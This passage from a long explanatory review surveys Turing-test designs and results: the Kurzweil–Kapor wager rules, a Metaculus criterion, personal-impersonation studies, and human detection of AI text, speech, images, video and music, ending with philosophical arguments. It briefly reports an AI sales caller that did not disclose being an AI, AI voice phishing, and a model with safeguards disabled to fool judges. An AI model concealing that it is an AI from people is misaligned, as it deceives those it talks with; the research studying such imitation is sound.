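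Informed judges are hard to select, because people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about language models did no better in the five-minute games. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is to run the experiment in two phases, first finding the best judges and then testing the machines against them. The first phase would have to be long, because if 100 people guessed at random for four rounds, the number each judge played in the five-minute games, about six would get all four right. The two phases should also use different machines, since the useful cues change from one model to the next.

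Paying judges for correct verdicts should lower the machine's win rate, and so should asking the human witnesses to do all they can to prove they are human. Nobody has measured how large these effects are for a strong, well-prompted model.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The best-known attempt to write such conditions down is a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager, and the stake, $20,000 according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil did not try to collect when the organizers of the 2014 event announced that Eugene Goostman had passed. He posted a transcript to show how poor the program was and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

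KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules for the wager's test. Each trial has one computer, three human witnesses and three judges. Every judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, or eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session has at least three trials.

A committee of three chooses the judges and the human witnesses. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or appoint someone to it, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses. The witnesses must be people the judges don't know, personally or by reputation. The judges need no knowledge of AI, though Kapor's side has a reason to want some who have it.

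Two of the rules make the judge's job harder. All four candidates may invent their life histories, so catching one in a lie about their hometown doesn't necessarily identify the machine. The judges must also be people whose intelligence hasn't been enhanced by a machine, even by using an external computer. Taken literally, this would stop a judge from running the conversation through a detector such as GPTZero.

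After the interviews, each judge labels each of the four candidates as human or machine. The computer passes this part if at least two of the three judges label it human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and each candidate's score is the median, or middle value, of its three ranks. The computer passes the ranking part if its score equals or exceeds those of two of the three humans. It must pass both parts to pass the trial.

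The ranking closes a loophole in the labeling. The rules don't require a judge to label exactly one candidate as a machine, so overly trusting judges could label all four as human and let any computer through. With the ranking, they would still have to compare the computer with the other candidates.

### How a perfect imitator can lose

A perfect imitator writes exactly as people do, so the judges have nothing to go on. Suppose each judge knows that one of the four candidates is a machine and picks one at random to label as the machine. Each judge then has a 3/4 chance of picking one of the humans, and the chance that at least two of the three judges do so is

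3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 54/64 ≈ 84%

So the perfect imitator fails the labeling part about 16% of the time.

The computer fails the ranking part much more often. It passes if its median rank places it first or second among the four candidates, which happens at least half the time because nothing sets it apart from the humans. Ties can only help it, since it has to match two humans, not beat them. If the three judges always agree, there are no ties and its chance of passing is exactly 50%.

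If the judges rank independently and at random, the top two candidates always meet the standard. The third also meets it when it ties with the second, which happens two times in nine, and the fourth meets it when it ties with the second and third, one time in 36. On average, 2.25 of the four candidates meet the standard, so the computer has a 2.25/4, or about 56%, chance of being one of them.

The chance of passing both parts is also 56% if each judge labels the candidate they rank lowest as the machine, because the labeling part then never eliminates a computer that would have passed the ranking. A computer fails the labeling part only if at least two judges rank it last, which gives it a median rank of 1. Each judge can rank only one candidate last, so every human then has a higher median, and the computer fails the ranking too.

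A fourth human in the computer's seat would do no better than this, so it matters how many trials the computer has to pass, which the rules don't specify. If the trials are independent, a perfect imitator would pass all three 18% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and at least one 92% of the time. Depending on which requirement the committee adopts, the same machine would probably lose the bet for Kurzweil in a given session or very likely win it. There is still time to settle this, because the committee has yet to write detailed procedures for each session, and the two bettors can amend the general rules if they agree that these are inconsistent, unfair or impossible to carry out.

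An imperfect machine can also pass by luck. If each judge picks out the computer half the time, which is twice the rate expected from guessing, the computer passes the labeling part in half its trials. Kurzweil's side can also try more than once. Any committee member who raises the money can call for a session before the final one in 2029, though the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two early sessions. A computer with a 20% chance of passing a session would have a 49% chance of passing at least one of three.

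Three trials produce only nine verdicts on the computer. If judges identified it in three of the nine, their true success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 65%, so the result would be weak evidence about whether the machine was indistinguishable from people. That may be acceptable for settling a bet, but a scientific claim would need many more judges.

### The long, informed, adversarial test

The forecasting site Metaculus sets stricter conditions but a more lenient pass mark. In its question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), forecasters predict the date of the first credible report that an AI system has passed, and Metaculus defines each adjective in the title.

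The test is long if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if all the judges and human witnesses have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. It is adversarial if the judges try as hard as they can to unmask the AI and the human witnesses try equally hard to show that they are human. The humans are in effect one team, and they lose together if the AI passes. This addresses the complaint about Jones and Bergen's uncoached witnesses.

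The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses.

| | Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours for each interview | At least two consecutive hours |
| Channel | Text only | Any, as long as it allows natural language |
| Judges | Three, with no required expertise | Any number, all experts on current AI and its failures |
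| Humans | Three, unknown to the judges, told to respond in as human a way as possible | Any number, also experts, trying to prove that they are human |
| Pass mark | Two of three judges label the computer human, and its median rank at least equals that of two of the three humans | At least half of the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the humans |
| Chance that a perfect imitator passes | About 56% per trial | About 93% with three judges and five humans |

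With five human witnesses, the AI passes if half of the judges rank it as more human than at least one of the humans. A judge who cannot tell the six candidates apart and ranks them at random puts the AI last one time in six. A perfect imitator therefore nearly always passes, and its chance of passing gets closer to certainty as the number of judges grows.

This leniency means that a fairly obvious machine can pass too. Suppose each judge puts the AI last half the time, three times as often as chance would. With an odd number of judges, it would pass half its tests. If impressions of humanness follow bell curves, as in the formula for three-party tests, the same judges would pick it as the human in only about 20% of three-party games. ELIZA did about that well with ordinary judges in five minutes. Experts with two hours would be much harder to fool than those judges, but passing this test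 would show only that the AI was sometimes mistaken for a person under hard questioning, not that it was indistinguishable from one.

The question also counts only the first success. If ten laboratories ran such tests and one machine passed by luck, the nine failures wouldn't affect the answer, unless the site's administrators judged that the test was badly designed.

### Has anyone run a test like these?

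No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to meet either set of conditions, or even to combine an hour of continuous questioning with judges who are experts on AI. So there is no direct evidence on whether a recent model, given a good persona prompt, would pass such a test.

One reason is the amount of judging time required. The 396 fifteen-minute games took 99 hours of judges' time. The same number of hours would cover about four trials under the wager's rules, which would yield twelve verdicts on the computer. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within five points requires about 385 games. At two hours each, those games would take about 770 hours of expert judging, plus the time of equally expert human witnesses.

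The Finnish test, with games of up to 100 minutes, comes closest in length, but its judges were ordinary people who asked only about five questions each. Segersven and Henttonen had the judges give a verdict after every answer and at the end, and sorted their reasons by type. A long conversation lets judges compare answers, but they relied mainly on how an answer fitted with earlier ones in only nine of 178 cases, and only six of the 36 judges ever did so. Half of the judges began with language, such as slang and grammar, which turned out to be the most misleading kind of evidence.

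Excluding undecided cases, judges were right in 49% of verdicts on single answers and 52% of final verdicts. Seeing the whole conversation barely helped them, but each conversation had only a few questions.

A few tests have used judges who are experts in a subject other than AI. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) had rock climbers question another climber and ChatGPT-4, asking whatever they thought would tell the two apart. The model passed as a climber in several areas of conversation but failed in one, the experience of having a body. Segersven and Mannila, summarizing this pilot study in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, write that the model got the jargon and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

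That suggests a promising line of questioning for a longer test, since climbers share experiences that few people write down in detail. But evidence of physical presence and sensation didn't help the Finnish judges, who were right in 7 of the 14 verdicts that relied on it. The Finnish test used a newer model and judges who shared no special expertise. Either difference could explain the result, as could chance, given so few verdicts.

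Expertise in a subject may also help judges less directly than expected. Segersven and Mannila describe a game in which a professional programmer, acting as judge, asked two witnesses what they do when they get stuck. One gave an orderly series of steps, from checking the error messages to asking colleagues. The other began by saying it depends on the problem. The judge correctly chose the second as the human, partly because programming problems do vary and partly because the first answer, with all its commas, read like a list. Someone with no programming experience could also have noticed the list-like style.

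### Passing for one particular person

Another way to make the test stricter is to require the machine to pass for someone the judge knows. *Who are you?*, a 2026 paper by researchers at the University of Illinois, introduced such a test, the Personal Imitation Game. The judge chats with two players in a shared room for up to ten minutes. One is the target, a person the judge knows, who behaves naturally, and the other is an impersonator pretending to be the target. The judge then says which is which.

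The researchers first ran the game with people in all three roles, using ten groups of three friends. The friends had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. In each round, the judge and the target split a $10 prize if the judge was right, and the impersonator kept it if the judge was wrong. Players who asked off-topic personal questions, like what they had given each other for a birthday, risked losing the prize. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which is not clearly better than guessing.

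The researchers then built a machine to impersonate the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro with no extra training. Before each reply, software searched about 434,000 messages from eleven years of his chats, 39% of them written by him, and added the 50 passages most relevant to the conversation to the prompt. The prompt also included his scores on a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography.

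The judges were 20 of the author's friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to thirteen years. Nobody told them that a machine was playing. In one round, the machine competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the author. In another, it competed against the author himself.

| Player posing as the target | Opponent | Rounds won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | The real target | 13 of 30 (43%) | 27–61% |
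| The machine | A friend, also posing as the author | 7 of 10 (70%) | 40–89% |
| The machine | The real author | 7 of 20 (35%) | 18–57% |

None of these results differs significantly from 50%, but there were too few rounds to show much. Even if friends could pick the author over the machine 65% of the time, a study with 20 rounds would find no significant difference about three times in four. *Who are you?* therefore presents its ranking, with the machine better than a friend but worse than the man himself, as a hypothesis for a larger study.

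The comparison between the first and last rows is close to Turing's original criterion, which requires a machine to fool the judge as often as a human impostor does. The machine won 35% of its rounds against the real target, and human friends won 43% of theirs. These results are consistent with the machine being as good as a friend, slightly better, or much worse.

The conditions also favored the machine. The author played two games at once and sent about 12 messages in each, while the real targets in the all-human games sent about 23. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 judges said they had suspected it. But all the judges had already seen the machine's messages in an earlier round, which may have helped some of them.

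Many of the machine's failures came from overdoing the imitation. Judges noticed the same greeting three times, too many emojis, and a favorite phrase that the author normally saves for the end of a conversation. One judge was suspicious because he had called the machine incompetent and it hadn't argued, though the real author would have. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to stay on topic. The prompt also forbade repeated messages, but the model still repeated some. Faults like these should be easier to notice in a longer conversation, because a greeting repeated three times is much stronger evidence of a machine than a greeting used once.

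*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) was a larger, two-party study in which 114 people held three-minute chats with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The models had 12 people to imitate. Judges called the real person human in 71% of chats, the best model in 44%, the best model that relied on prompting alone (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in 25%, and GPT-4o in 5%.

The 44% and 71% correspond to a win rate of about 32% in a three-party test, close to the Illinois system's 35% against the author. Both win rates are well below those of persona-prompted models with strangers, although the models differ and the comparison is loose.

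The best model in that study was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model further trained on the target's own messages. It still scored 42% without access to a store of the target's memories, so the memories made little difference beyond what chance could explain. In a three-minute chat, writing like the friend seems to matter more than having access to the friend's memories.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared how well strangers and friends could recognize a person's answers. A volunteer supplied ten years of private messages and answered 60 questions about daily life and personal opinions. Five systems built on a small language model answered the same questions in the volunteer's place. Seven friends and five strangers then ranked the six answers to each question by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. The strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer,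 ranked one system's answers above the real ones. The friends ranked the real answers first most often.

The system that beat the volunteer when strangers judged used retrieved memories and had no training on the volunteer's style. When friends judged, systems of that kind did worst. Tuning a machine to convince strangers could therefore make it worse at fooling people who know the person it imitates. The test had one volunteer and twelve judges, so it shows that results with strangers and friends can differ, but not how often they do.

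Whether it is harder to pass for a particular person than for people in general depends on what the judge is allowed to ask. A friend who can ask about anything can test for shared memories, including conversations that happened only face to face and so aren't in any archive of messages. The Personal Imitation Game rules out most of these questions, which is probably why even human impostors succeeded almost as often as they failed. Shared memories still came up. The real author once mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, and the judge identified him by it. The machine was in the same chat room and had access to the exchange, but didn't join in.

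## Telling machine from human in speech, images, music and group discussion

The machines that passed did so in private typed chats, where a judge could ask them questions. People also encounter machine output in phone calls, comment threads, photographs and songs, often without being able to ask questions. A judge can look for weaknesses during a live conversation, but the maker of a finished work can remove them before anyone sees it. So a machine may pass with finished work and still fail in conversation.

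### Six tasks in language and vision

In the broadest comparison, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. In the three language tasks, people and machines captioned photographs, gave the first word that another word brought to mind, or chatted. In two of the three vision tasks, they named the main color of an image or three things in it. In the third, an eye tracker recorded where people looked in an image, and the machines predicted a sequence of such points.

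In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 machine judges tried to tell machine from human. In each test, a judge saw one answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine. Half of the answers and conversations came from humans, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the results for a simple classifier trained on labeled examples.

| Task | Human answers people called human | Machine answers people called machine | People right on average | Classifier right on average |
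|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% | Better than people |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| Main color | 55% | 61% | 58% | Worse than people |
| Objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

People did only a little better than guessing on every task. With eye movements, though, an imitation didn't have to be good to fool the judges, because they hardly knew what human eye movements look like. When the researchers laid one recorded pattern over different images, judges were right only half the time.

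The classifier did better than people on five of the six tasks, including conversation, where it read only single sentences and people read whole conversations. But it had learned from far more examples. When Zhang and colleagues limited its training to the few examples that people received in a version with feedback, people did better than the classifier on captions and about as well on conversation. The classifier still did better on word association, objects and eye movements. It generalized poorly in conversation, where it was slightly worse than people at detecting machines it had not trained on.

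People and the classifier also differed on which machine seemed most human. Judges called the chatbot Blenderbot human 67% of the time in conversations between two machines, and called real people human 64% of the time in conversations between two people. Yet the classifier detected Blenderbot more easily than any other conversational machine.

Most of these systems were built for a single task, and several are now old. The researchers therefore ran one general model, GPT-4o, on all six tasks without extra training. Judges were right 44% to 56% of the time, depending on the task, so one model could imitate people about as well as the specialized systems.

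Scoring well on a task and passing for human turned out to be only weakly related. Zhang and colleagues tested this on captions, where standard scores measure how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote. GIT scored higher than BLIP, but judges mistook BLIP for a human more often. The result is a little surprising, since these scores already reward some resemblance to people, but it rests on a handful of models and one task. More generally, a machine can imitate people better by making the same mistakes they do. If most people take a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a machine that answers "wolf" is a better imitator than one that correctly answers "dog".

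For the conversations in the table, judges could only read finished transcripts. Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test on a phone app, with GPT-3.5 as the machine and 1 to 20 exchanges. Judges were right every time, even when the human witnesses tried to write like machines.

Live questioning may not be the only reason for the jump from 57% to 100%, because the machine was also badly prepared. When asked something personal or unsafe, GPT-3.5 might answer that it was an AI program. Its replies also differed from people's in length and timing, although the researchers had added delays and word limits. When they replaced it with a Llama 3 model whose safeguards they had disabled, judges started making mistakes. In those 188 games, with up to eight exchanges each, judges did better as the conversation got longer. Live questioning helps most when questions can expose a fault in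 the machine, and declaring itself an AI is about the easiest such fault to find and fix.

### Discussions with several participants

A machine that writes a whole discussion has to sound like several different people. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Collective Turing Test* with threads from the discussion site Reddit. Participants read a post followed by two threads of equal length and structure, one real and one written by a language model, and had to pick the real one. The researchers prompted the model to behave like Reddit users, without giving any of them a character.

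After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,205 verdicts from 203 participants, who were right 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o but only 56% against Llama 3 70B, a smaller model. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Llama may have been trained on more social media and that further training had made GPT-4o more polished. The overall error rate of 39% exceeds the 30% in Turing's forecast, which the researchers treat as the traditional pass mark. Neither model reached a 50% win rate, though Llama came close.

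The researchers expected longer threads to be easier to judge. Accuracy rose as threads lengthened to eight comments, but fell back to near chance at 16. Only the eight-comment threads differed significantly from single comments, so the rise and fall may be random variation. If the pattern is real, fatigue is a likely cause, since a longer thread contains at least as much evidence as its first eight comments but a tired reader may not use it.

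Nearly all of the 58 most accurate participants gave reasons that the researchers could sort. About half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor, and others mentioned formality, politeness and too much agreement. Some said the machine's comments were too long, although the model had instructions to match the word counts of the real ones. Bouleimen and colleagues think the machine's comments may have felt longer because they said less in the same number of words.

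*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* describes a test that put people and language models into live discussions in rooms of four. The participants, known only as A, B, C and D, talked for three minutes about anything they liked. Nobody knew how many of the others were human. Afterwards everyone, including the language models, named the participants they thought were people.

People's accuracy was 72%, but it is unclear how good that is because the figure could count either whole answers or individual participants. According to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, an answer was correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else. Guessing would achieve this one time in eight, so 72% would be excellent. But the other figures also fit a count of individuals. People found 66% of the humans, and half of those they called human were machines. If the 72% counts individuals, these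 figures imply that about 28% of the participants being judged were human, so labeling everyone a machine would also have been 72% accurate.

Even on that less favorable reading, people could tell the difference to some extent, since they would have called 66% of the humans human but only about a quarter of the machines. The language models were worse judges, with 47% accuracy, and called too many participants human.

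A group chat can expose a machine by how often it writes, because each participant decides when to speak, whereas in a typed interview the witness and judge take turns. In a study with 17 human participants and four models, each model sent about 3.5 times as many messages as a person did, and its messages were more than three times as long as the human average of 5.3 words. People made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the models. Qwen2.5-14B, the model that people found hardest to identify, also misspelled more than the other models, though with so few participants this could be a coincidence. All four models were small, and a better prompt could probably have made them write less often.

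### Recorded and live speech

Speech adds breathing, rhythm, emotion and timing to words. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems, which listen to speech and answer aloud. Twenty-eight speakers from ten countries and regions recorded conversations with nine systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English or Chinese. Most conversations lasted 20 to 60 seconds. Some prompts gave the system a human role, such as a mother asking about exam results, or told it to sound more human.

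By September 2025, 397 listeners had given 2,968 verdicts on these recordings and on conversations between people. They called the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Using the lower of the two human figures, the formula for three-party tests gives the best system a win rate of about 24%, similar to ELIZA's in typed games.

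The systems failed even though the researchers had made the test easier for them. They cut recordings in which a system said it was an AI, evened out the pauses between speakers, and discarded many human conversations with interruptions, which most of the systems couldn't imitate. Listeners would probably have identified even more machines if the researchers had kept the original pauses and interruptions.

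Raters scored each conversation on 18 traits. The content of the machines' speech was rarely the problem, and they came close to people on logic, pronunciation and remembering what had been said. They did badly on delivery. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they seldom hesitated, said "um" or audibly took a breath. They were also too agreeable. For example, a system told about a plan to spend five days traveling around Korea might praise the idea excessively.

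Another set of recordings helps separate the effect of the voice from the effect of what is said. Speech synthesizers read out scripts, some of them adapted from real human conversations, and listeners called these recordings human about 36% of the time. That rate was higher than for most of the nine systems but far lower than for real people. A good script therefore helped, but the synthetic voices still led listeners to identify many of the recordings as machine-made.

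Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. Jones and Bergen found no such consistent advantage in typed games. One possible reason is that the speech systems still talked much like the assistants these listeners used every day, while a persona prompt hides that style in text.

Nine general-purpose models judged the recordings correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. The audio version of GPT-4o labeled nearly every recording human. A model that the researchers trained to rate the 18 traits and combine the ratings was right 96% of the time.

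People find it much harder to judge shorter recordings of single voices. In a study by the psychologist Nadine Lavan's team, people heard 80 samples, half of them real and half synthetic. When the synthetic voice was a clone of a real person's, their judgments were little better than chance, according to Briefly's *Humans flunk the Turing test for voices as bots get chattier*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people mistook a clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often listeners judge two genuine recordings of the same person to be the same speaker. If that rate were also near 80%, the clones would be nearly perfect.

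These results are compatible with the failure of the nine speech-to-speech systems, because a clone reading a sentence only has to sound right, while a system in conversation also has to laugh, hesitate and object at the right moments. But the choice of system matters too. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* describes an experiment with 4,100 people and six leading voice models, in which participants struggled to distinguish AI voices from human callers. Two of those models came from Sesame and ElevenLabs, which had no systems among the nine.

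The newest systems are designed to fix the faults the listeners heard. In October 2026 the payments company Block presented a model that listens while it talks. According to Block's *Dessa*, the model learned when to interrupt, murmur agreement or laugh mid-sentence by training only on recorded human conversation. The company calls it the most authentic model of its kind, but it has published demonstrations and no test with judges. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, notes that the demonstrations were hand-picked. Such clips don't show how often the model sounds wrong. Still, results from September 2025 are a poor guide to what a caller might hear now.

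### Images, video and music

A viewer can't question a photograph, so results depend heavily on which pictures the experimenter chose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) showed 165 people sets of 20 images from a pool of 120. The real ones came from a large public collection, and the others from the image generator Midjourney. People were right 54% of the time and improved little when they tried again. But Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases. The result shows that a person with some patience can use Midjourney to make pictures that most viewers can't identify, but it is weak evidence about the average generated image.

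Generated video used to be easier to recognize than generated images, because a generator has to get the movement right as well as the picture. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how well people recognize it, using silent five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labeled 30 clips each, some from this collection and some from older ones. They recognized 53% of the new generated clips as fake, compared with 70% to 75% of the older fakes.

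Participants called 53% of the fake clips fake but only 24% of the real ones. If they had been guessing, they would have called both kinds fake at about the same rate. Shykula and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe 53% as near chance and claim in the paper's subtitle that we cannot tell fake from real anymore.

The claim does hold for one generator. When LTX 2.3 generated clips from the first frame of a real video, viewers called 25% of them fake, almost exactly the rate at which they called real clips fake. With only 107 verdicts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 18% to 34%. At the other extreme, viewers correctly identified as fake 77% of the clips that Grok Imagine generated from a written description alone.

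Automatic detectors had trouble with different clips than people did. Guessing would score 50%, and three of the nine detectors scored 80% to 84% on the LTX clips, which people couldn't recognize as machine-made. On the Grok clips, which people usually caught, eight of the nine did worse than guessing. The researchers blame much of this on the detectors' training, which used older videos with altered faces. After they retrained one detector on clips from a single newer generator, its score on the Grok clips rose from 67% to 97%, so those clips did differ detectably from real video, as machine-written text did from human writing.

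A smaller experiment shows how much these results vary with the material. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) had 87 people judge 18 real and 18 generated clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature. People identified 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those made from a written description. With LTX 2.3, the clips made from an image were harder to identify than those made from text, so neither method is reliably more convincing. Viewers also mistook real footage for generated footage more than a third of the time, and did worst with the nature scenes.

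Sound may help expose a fake video. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated content combining video, audio and text seems easier to detect than text or audio alone, presumably because the parts have to match. If a clip of someone speaking is muted, the generator doesn't have to match the lips to the words.

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played listeners pairs of songs and asked which was made by AI. Ordinary users had made the AI songs with the commercial service Suno, so the researchers had not picked them for quality. Listeners identified the AI song more reliably when the two songs were similar. This may be because a difference in genre distracts the listener, while an odd voice or strange production stands out more between similar songs. Listeners mostly cited vocals and technical qualities of that kind to explain their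 choices.

*Melody or Machine* (2025) instead asked listeners which of two songs sounded more realistic, and turned their answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Some AI songs rated higher than the human ones. The models or their settings made a large difference. New songs from the service Udio scored 1,093, while Udio songs from an existing dataset scored 887. By the usual chess formula, listeners would choose the new songs over the dataset songs about 77% of the time. But a song can sound more realistic than a human recording and still be recognizable as AI. As with GPT-4.5's wins, if listeners consistently choose the AI songs, they must hear some difference.

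### When nobody has warned the judge

The participants in all the detection experiments above knew they were looking for a machine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) points out that such studies typically use a fixed set of items and an explicit task, unlike what people encounter online. Outside a laboratory, people must first think to ask whether they are dealing with a machine or its work.

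In 2026, an AI caller named "Daniel" phoned a radio presenter in Brisbane shortly before a live broadcast and tried to talk about selling property. According to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), the caller did not say at first that it was an AI system, and she took several minutes to realize. The case is impressive because she listens to voices for a living, but she was about to go on air and had no reason to suspect that the caller was a machine.

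A machine going unnoticed is much weaker evidence that people can't tell it from a human than a machine passing a test, because people sensibly ignore unlikely possibilities. Suppose a listener can tell human from machine voices with a sensitivity d′ of 1.5, which is quite good, and tries to be right as often as possible. In a test where half the callers are machines, the listener would catch 77% of them. If only one caller in 100 is a machine, the same listener needs evidence of more than 99 to 1 before "machine" becomes the better guess, and would catch about 1% of the machines, even though they sound the same as in the test.

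Most people don't calculate like this, and a busy person may pay even less attention. By the same calculation, people should become more suspicious as machine callers become common. They would then catch more machines even if the voices stayed the same, but they would also accuse more human callers of being machines.

Another weakness of field cases is that nobody knows how many there are, so a single case can't give a detection rate. The Brisbane call became a story because the presenter noticed the machine. Calls in which the machine fails within two seconds are too dull to report, and people can't report a machine they never noticed. The Brisbane case also lacks the comparison that a Turing test depends on, since nobody recorded how often the presenter had suspected human salespeople of being machines.

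People may also not care whether a voice is human. *Study: Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air* (Coats, 2026) describes a blind study in which 1,326 weekly radio listeners gave AI and human voiceovers nearly the same scores. Their reactions diverged only after they learned which was which. The similar scores don't show that the voices are indistinguishable, because two human announcers can earn the same score from listeners who can easily tell them apart.

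A fairer field test would assign people at random to a human or a machine caller and ask them afterwards whether they had suspected anything. The Illinois researchers did part of this when they asked friends and colleagues after the games whether any of them had suspected an AI. But a researcher can ask each person only once, because the question alerts them that they might be dealing with a machine.

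## Whether passing the test shows that a machine thinks

Even if a machine passed hours of questioning by experts, people could still disagree about whether it thinks, partly because they might mean different things by the word. Thinking is reasoning and using what one knows to respond sensibly, and philosophers in this debate mostly treat it as the same as intelligence. Understanding is grasping what words mean, which takes more than producing the right ones. Consciousness is having experiences, such as the taste of a strawberry. A machine might think without being conscious, and most of the classic arguments about the Turing test mainly concern just one of thinking, understanding or consciousness.

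Shieber (2004) explains the appeal of the test by comparing it with measuring length. To find out whether a stick is a meter long, you hold it against something you already accept as a meter long. If you can't distinguish their lengths, the stick is a meter long too. Similarly, a machine that is indistinguishable from a person in the relevant respects would be intelligent, because people are. The comparison is imperfect because a conversation shows only the machine's words, whereas you can see the stick's whole length.

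### Turing's argument

Turing didn't set out his argument in steps, but his 1950 paper supports this reconstruction:

1. We credit other people with thought because of how they behave, including what they say.
2. Conversation can test a person in almost any field of human endeavor.
3. A machine that does as well as people in such conversations gives us the same evidence of thought.
4. So anyone who credits people with thought but not the machine needs a reason for the difference.

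The conclusion allows for thinking machines that fail the test, so it doesn't define thinking as passing. Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person and therefore play the game badly. He called this objection "a very strong one" but saw no need to worry about it if a machine did play well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly reads him as claiming only that surviving repeated questioning by a suspicious judge would give us a prima facie reason to think that a machine is intelligent, which further evidence could overturn.

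Many commentators have nevertheless treated the test as a definition of intelligence. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* blames them for the misreading, arguing that Turing was always careful to write of a "game" and that others renamed it a test. That isn't quite right, since Turing twice called it "our test" in his own paper. But he didn't need a definition of intelligence for his argument, and most objections to using the test as one don't refute his argument.

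The second premise is much older than computers. Descartes claimed in the *Discourse on the Method* that no machine could arrange words to give a meaningful answer to whatever people said to it, as even "the dullest of men" can. Although he expected every machine to fail, he would have tested for the same ability as Turing.

However, the premise concerns what a conversation can test, and most judges in the five-minute games made small talk. A machine that answers four questions about its weekend hasn't shown that it can match people in almost every field. Turing's argument is therefore much weaker when applied to GPT-4.5 than it would be for a machine that had passed a long, adversarial test with informed judges.

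### What we know about other people

The first premise comes from Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same is true of other people. He wrote that instead of arguing about this forever, we have a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

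Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can produce thoughts, and other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did. These similarities give us evidence beyond behavior that other people think, and we don't have that evidence for a machine.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that we can't deny that a machine thinks just because it works differently from a human mind. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work quite differently from ours. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent after all.

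The missing evidence matters more for consciousness. If a person writes that a burn hurts, pain is the obvious explanation. A language model trained on many descriptions of burns might write the same sentence whether or not it felt anything, so the model's sentence is much weaker evidence of pain. Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. That is reasonable if the question is about thinking, but it also means that passing the test shows little about whether a machine feels anything.

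Turing's better answer to doubts about understanding was that examiners already use a two-party version of his game, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

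Language models can now hold conversations like this, but their explanations of their own choices may not be true. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, cites the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation. ChatGPT replied that Vera, the name in the text, is a woman's name. Rapaport asked how Fortnow knew that this was the real explanation rather than more statistically likely text. As Rapaport acknowledges, people also invent reasons for what they have done, even though they understand language. An examiner testing for understanding would therefore do better to keep asking about the poem than to ask the machine about itself.

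### A machine that looks up every reply

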